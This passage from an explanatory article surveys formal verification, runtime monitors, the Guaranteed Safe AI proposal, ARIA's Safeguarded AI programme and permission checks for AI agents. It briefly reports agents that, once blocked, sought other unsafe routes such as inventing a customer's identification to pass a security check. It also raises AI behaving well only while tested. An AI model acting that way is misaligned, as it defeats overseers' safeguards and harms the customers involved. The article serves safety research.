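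Koohestani built a prototype of AgentGuard and applied it to RepairAgent, a language-model agent with 14 tools for fixing bugs, which showed that the parts can work together in an existing agent. Koohestani didn't measure whether the predictions were accurate or whether the alarms prevented any failures, so the paper provides no evidence yet that AgentGuard makes an agent safer. Koohestani notes that developers have to define the states by hand and that repeatedly checking a complex model could take a lot of computation.

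### Other monitors and the state of the evidence

Probabilistic monitors are rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety requirements for language-model agents, and classified only ProbGuard as probabilistic. The count is incomplete, because a repeat of the review's search turned up ten earlier papers it had missed, including AgentGuard.

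More recent papers address different weaknesses of ProbGuard. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) learns models that allow for uncertainty in the transition probabilities, where ProbGuard uses point estimates. In its experiments, the learned monitors were more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives, especially those without a model. To handle open-ended actions, *VIGIL* (2026) lists the actions and values that occurred in a run and translates a written specification into rules about them. It then reports whether the run was safe, but doesn't estimate what the agent will do next.

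Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety requirements on these agents, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They gave seven of the field's nine main findings their lowest certainty rating, because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain. The 65% reduction in unsafe behaviour from ProbGuard's warnings, for instance, comes from a single study of household tasks.

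Writing the requirement correctly is a problem for every monitor. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o's output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2% on meaning. A monitor with a mistranslated rule could compute its probabilities correctly and still miss the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

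Blocking unsafe actions doesn't guarantee a good result either. In a τ-bench study covered by the review, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they looked for other unsafe routes, such as inventing a customer's identification to get past a security check. A chain learned from runs without blocking would be based on little or no data about this behaviour, so its predictions would be least reliable just after a block.

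Offering the agent a permitted alternative may work better. A system called Agent-C checks each tool call against rules about the order of actions while the language model is writing it, and steers the model towards a call that complies. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of useful results from 66.1% to 70.6%. Agent-C enforces fixed rules and doesn't compute probabilities, so it can't weigh a small risk against the value of finishing the task.

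## Whether the method can cover general-purpose AI

COOL-MC could check a taxi policy because the taxi's environment has only 8,576 states. A general-purpose AI system might write software for one user and answer a medical question for the next, and nobody can list every situation it will meet. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, nevertheless argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that developers of very capable systems should have to give a quantitative safety guarantee.

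### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

In the taxi check, the MDP was the world model, a PCTL formula was the specification, and Storm was the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest PCTL as one possible specification language, so their proposal resembles probabilistic model checking on a much larger scale.

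They mainly argue that testing can't provide enough assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A guarantee that covers everything the system could do doesn't depend on how it behaved in tests. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that has no quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans drugs that have none. But regulators get the figures for drugs from trials on patients, so the comparison supports numerical limits more than it supports proofs.

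The verifier can check each of the AI system's outputs before anyone uses it, instead of analysing the system itself. For example, a language model could design a controller for a power grid, and the verifier would check the controller against a model of the grid. Gross did this on a small scale when he had language models write policy networks and checked the networks with COOL-MC. A component that lets through only verified outputs is called a gatekeeper. This approach can work however large or opaque the AI system is, but the world model still has to predict what each output would do.

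Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to write such a model of human users or the world economy by hand. They suggest that language models could write it as a probabilistic program, which human experts would then audit.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme has changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the ARIA document behind the programme, lists COOL-MC and a survey of probabilistic model checking among its references. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind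 gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to train specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the skills needed anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says this was because rapid progress had disproved one of the programme's assumptions, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

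The programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to build an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents can write models and proofs. Ammann wants the toolkit to handle continuous states, random events and unknown probabilities together. One example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Three of the active projects in ARIA's *Funded projects* are close to the methods in earlier sections:

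| Project | Leader | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| SAINT | Alessandro Abate, Oxford | Formal certification of AI agents |
| ULTIMATE | Radu Calinescu, York | Modelling, verification and synthesis for stochastic systems |
| Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic | Mirco Giacobbe, Birmingham | Certificates for requirements about the order of events |

ARIA has also committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

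Among the earlier projects, a team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising applications. It is now building and testing solutions with companies. This work is useful preparation but not yet evidence that a guarantee holds in use. ARIA changed direction because of the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not because an experiment with gatekeepers had failed. Gatekeepers are still largely untested as a way to make general-purpose systems safe.

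### Modelling the open world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can build the world models that the proposal needs. The main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing, since mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such modelling would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

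The best reply is to prove something narrower. As a reader pointed out in response to Dickson, Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a reliable way to compare each order with it, but it doesn't require simulating a body. But the proof would cover only the pathogens on the list, and a very capable AI system might design one that isn't on it.

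Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If a system provably meets its specification in the model over $n$ steps, it meets it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00001. Showing with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is that small would take about 300,000 independent steps without an error in the model, all observed in conditions like those the system will meet. That may be possible for a warehouse robot, but a general-purpose system keeps meeting new conditions.

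One proposal is to model human behaviour with worst-case sets. The world model lists everything a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification for every possibility, as in a robust MDP or a stochastic game. This works when the system can stay safe whatever people do. It fails for a chatbot that answers questions. The set would have to include readers who misuse almost any answer, so only a chatbot that says nothing useful would pass.

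A bolder reply is that AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a world model good enough to find one harmful plan that works may not be good enough to rule out harm, which requires predicting the results of every plan. An AI system might also have accurate knowledge that nobody can extract in a form people can check.

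Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make the probability computed from the model accurate.

### Specifying harm

A specification for a general-purpose assistant would need to define harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this is difficult. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and how. The specification could instead forbid advice that the AI system believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to determine what the system believes.

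Engineers often replace a vague concept with something they can measure. The measure may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail when a system optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a specification wrongly accepts one harmful plan in 10,000. A random choice would almost never pick that plan, but if the harm is what makes it profitable, an AI system searching for the most profitable acceptable plan will pick it every time. The same happens when the error is in the world model.

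A conservative specification forbids more than necessary so that it doesn't have to define harm. For instance, a rule that a drone must stay 50 metres from people prevents collisions without defining injury. Such rules make a system less useful and sometimes less safe. A medical chatbot that refuses every question about doses will never recommend an overdose, but it also won't warn a patient who is about to take one. Conservative specifications therefore suit tasks where doing nothing is safe.

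Another option is to specify the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is clear enough to check in a model of traffic. However, the model then has to include how often the camera misses people.

### Whether the proof matches the machine

Dickson's most general objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not physical objects. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered programming errors, but not a faulty transistor or whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

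Dickson also claims that most supporters of the proposal expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues is less demanding, since it accepts a proved upper bound on the probability of failure. This bound would still depend on the model, as does any estimate an engineer makes before building a bridge.

Fallback controllers can limit the damage when the model is wrong. In Dalrymple and colleagues' design for a self-driving car, a monitor checks whether the car is still in the conditions that the model covers. If it isn't, a backup system takes over with fewer requirements and weaker assumptions. If a car left the modelled conditions on 1% of trips and the monitor missed 5% of these cases, one trip in 2,000 would continue under a guarantee that no longer applied. The backup also needs a safe action to take, such as pulling over, and a chatbot has no equivalent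 once somebody has read its answer.

A further problem is showing that a proof describes the machine in use. Dickson notes that people who use a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the system the proof describes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that reveals tampering, and Ammann lists this among the problems the ARIA programme still has to solve.

### AI-written proofs

Other objections concern the proof itself. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that verification faces fundamental limits, and reports that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case efficiently. Engineers don't need one that does, because they can design systems to be easy to verify, as Tegmark's co-author Steve Omohundro points out in a reply to Dickson's article.

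The other objection, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, is that proofs take too much expert labour. Recent work has greatly weakened this objection, at least for software. Anthropic reports in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work, done with the company Theorem, also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026).

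*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 points at which automated tests feed data into the libraries. For each point, they show that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash or memory error. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so no test could try them all. The proofs don't show that the libraries compute the right answers. They also assume a particular model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design less common than x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux.

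AI has reduced the effort of verification in other projects. For *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) supervised an AI agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, and a proof tool confirmed 49,280 conditions about the code. Supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand. According to the Lean project (2026), Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

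Proofs that take little effort to produce can still miss serious mistakes. The proofs of Philipp's software missed several critical defects. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a verified version of the compression library zlib with a bug in the underlying runtime software, which the proof didn't cover. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that the hard part is now choosing the right specification and model.

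### Why cheaper proofs don't make the probabilities more accurate

A proof about risk has the form "if the model is right, the risk is at most this much". For the software agent that always goes fast and repairs its slips, a model checker proves the worst-case bound of 1.66% by solving the equations automatically. But the agent can exceed that bound if harder jobs make slips more common than the data suggested. The theorem would still be true, but its condition would no longer hold, and a longer proof wouldn't reveal this.

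The models behind Claude's proofs are easier to get right than models of human behaviour. A processor follows a written standard, so a modeller can copy its rules from the same document the manufacturer used. No standard describes how pedestrians cross a road or how customers reply to an agent, so those probabilities have to come from observation, and people can change their behaviour afterwards. Dickson anticipated this difference, expecting AI to help with theorem proving but much less with modelling.

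AI-written proofs could still help probabilistic methods by reducing the work of finding certificates for neural controllers and of verifying the code of shields and monitors. Secure software also gives a misbehaving AI system fewer weaknesses to exploit. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

### Limiting permissions instead of behaviour

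Some guarantees for AI agents don't need probabilities. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes work on OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolated environments. A supervisor outside the agent's environment checks each outgoing request against a set of access rules. According to NVIDIA, the supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not change it, and it keeps real passwords out of the agent's reach.

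An agent that works for a long time may need new permissions, and people can't carefully review every change. Watson's approach is to have Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, check the changes. Let $N(r)$ mean that the new rules allow request $r$, and $B(r)$ that the request is within the operator's limits. Z3 looks for a request that makes this formula true:

$$N(r) \land \neg B(r)$$

If there is none, the new rules never allow anything beyond the limits. Otherwise, Z3 returns a request that breaks them.

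Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar tool, using the example of a rule that allows network ports 80 and 443 in production. If an agent rewrites the rule as "port 80 in production, or port 443", the new rule looks almost the same but also allows port 443 outside production. A solver immediately finds this difference, which a few tests could easily miss.

The check covers every request the agent could make, so the limit holds even if the agent tries to evade it. In this respect it is like a classical shield, which allows no risk under any policy. The model is more reliable than one of human behaviour because engineers wrote the rules. The guarantee still requires the supervisor to work correctly and the agent to have no way to bypass it.

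Access rules usually apply to one request at a time. An agent might be allowed to read customer records and to post on a public website, and cause harm only by reading the records and then posting. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, reports that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar, a rule language in which a program can always determine how two sets of rules compare, and plans to add temporal rules, which could forbid posting after reading the records.

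### Which risks each limit can address

| Risk | Limit on permissions | Limit on probability |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database that it has no reason to change | Can prevent it | Unnecessary if the permission is blocked |
| An agent that has to edit a database makes a harmful edit | Can't tell good edits from bad ones | Can limit it, using error rates from similar work |
| A robot hits a person | Can close off areas or cap the speed | Can limit it, using a model of how people move |
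| An agent behaves well only during tests | Still holds | Holds if the bound covers every policy, but not if it comes from test runs |
| Somebody uses an agent's answer to cause harm elsewhere | Can only block the topic | Needs a model of people's intentions, which nobody has |

The two kinds of limit work well together. In the original model of the software agent, the worst possible policy does harm in 4.44% of runs, because it goes fast and never repairs a slip. If the supervisor responds to a slip by blocking every request except the repair until the agent has run it, the worst policy does harm in 1.23% of runs. If the probability of a slip is known only to lie between 0.08 and 0.13, the figure is at most 1.66%. These figures apply to any agent, including one that is trying to do harm. For an agent that can run any program, permissions would first have to reduce its possible actions to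 a list short enough to model.
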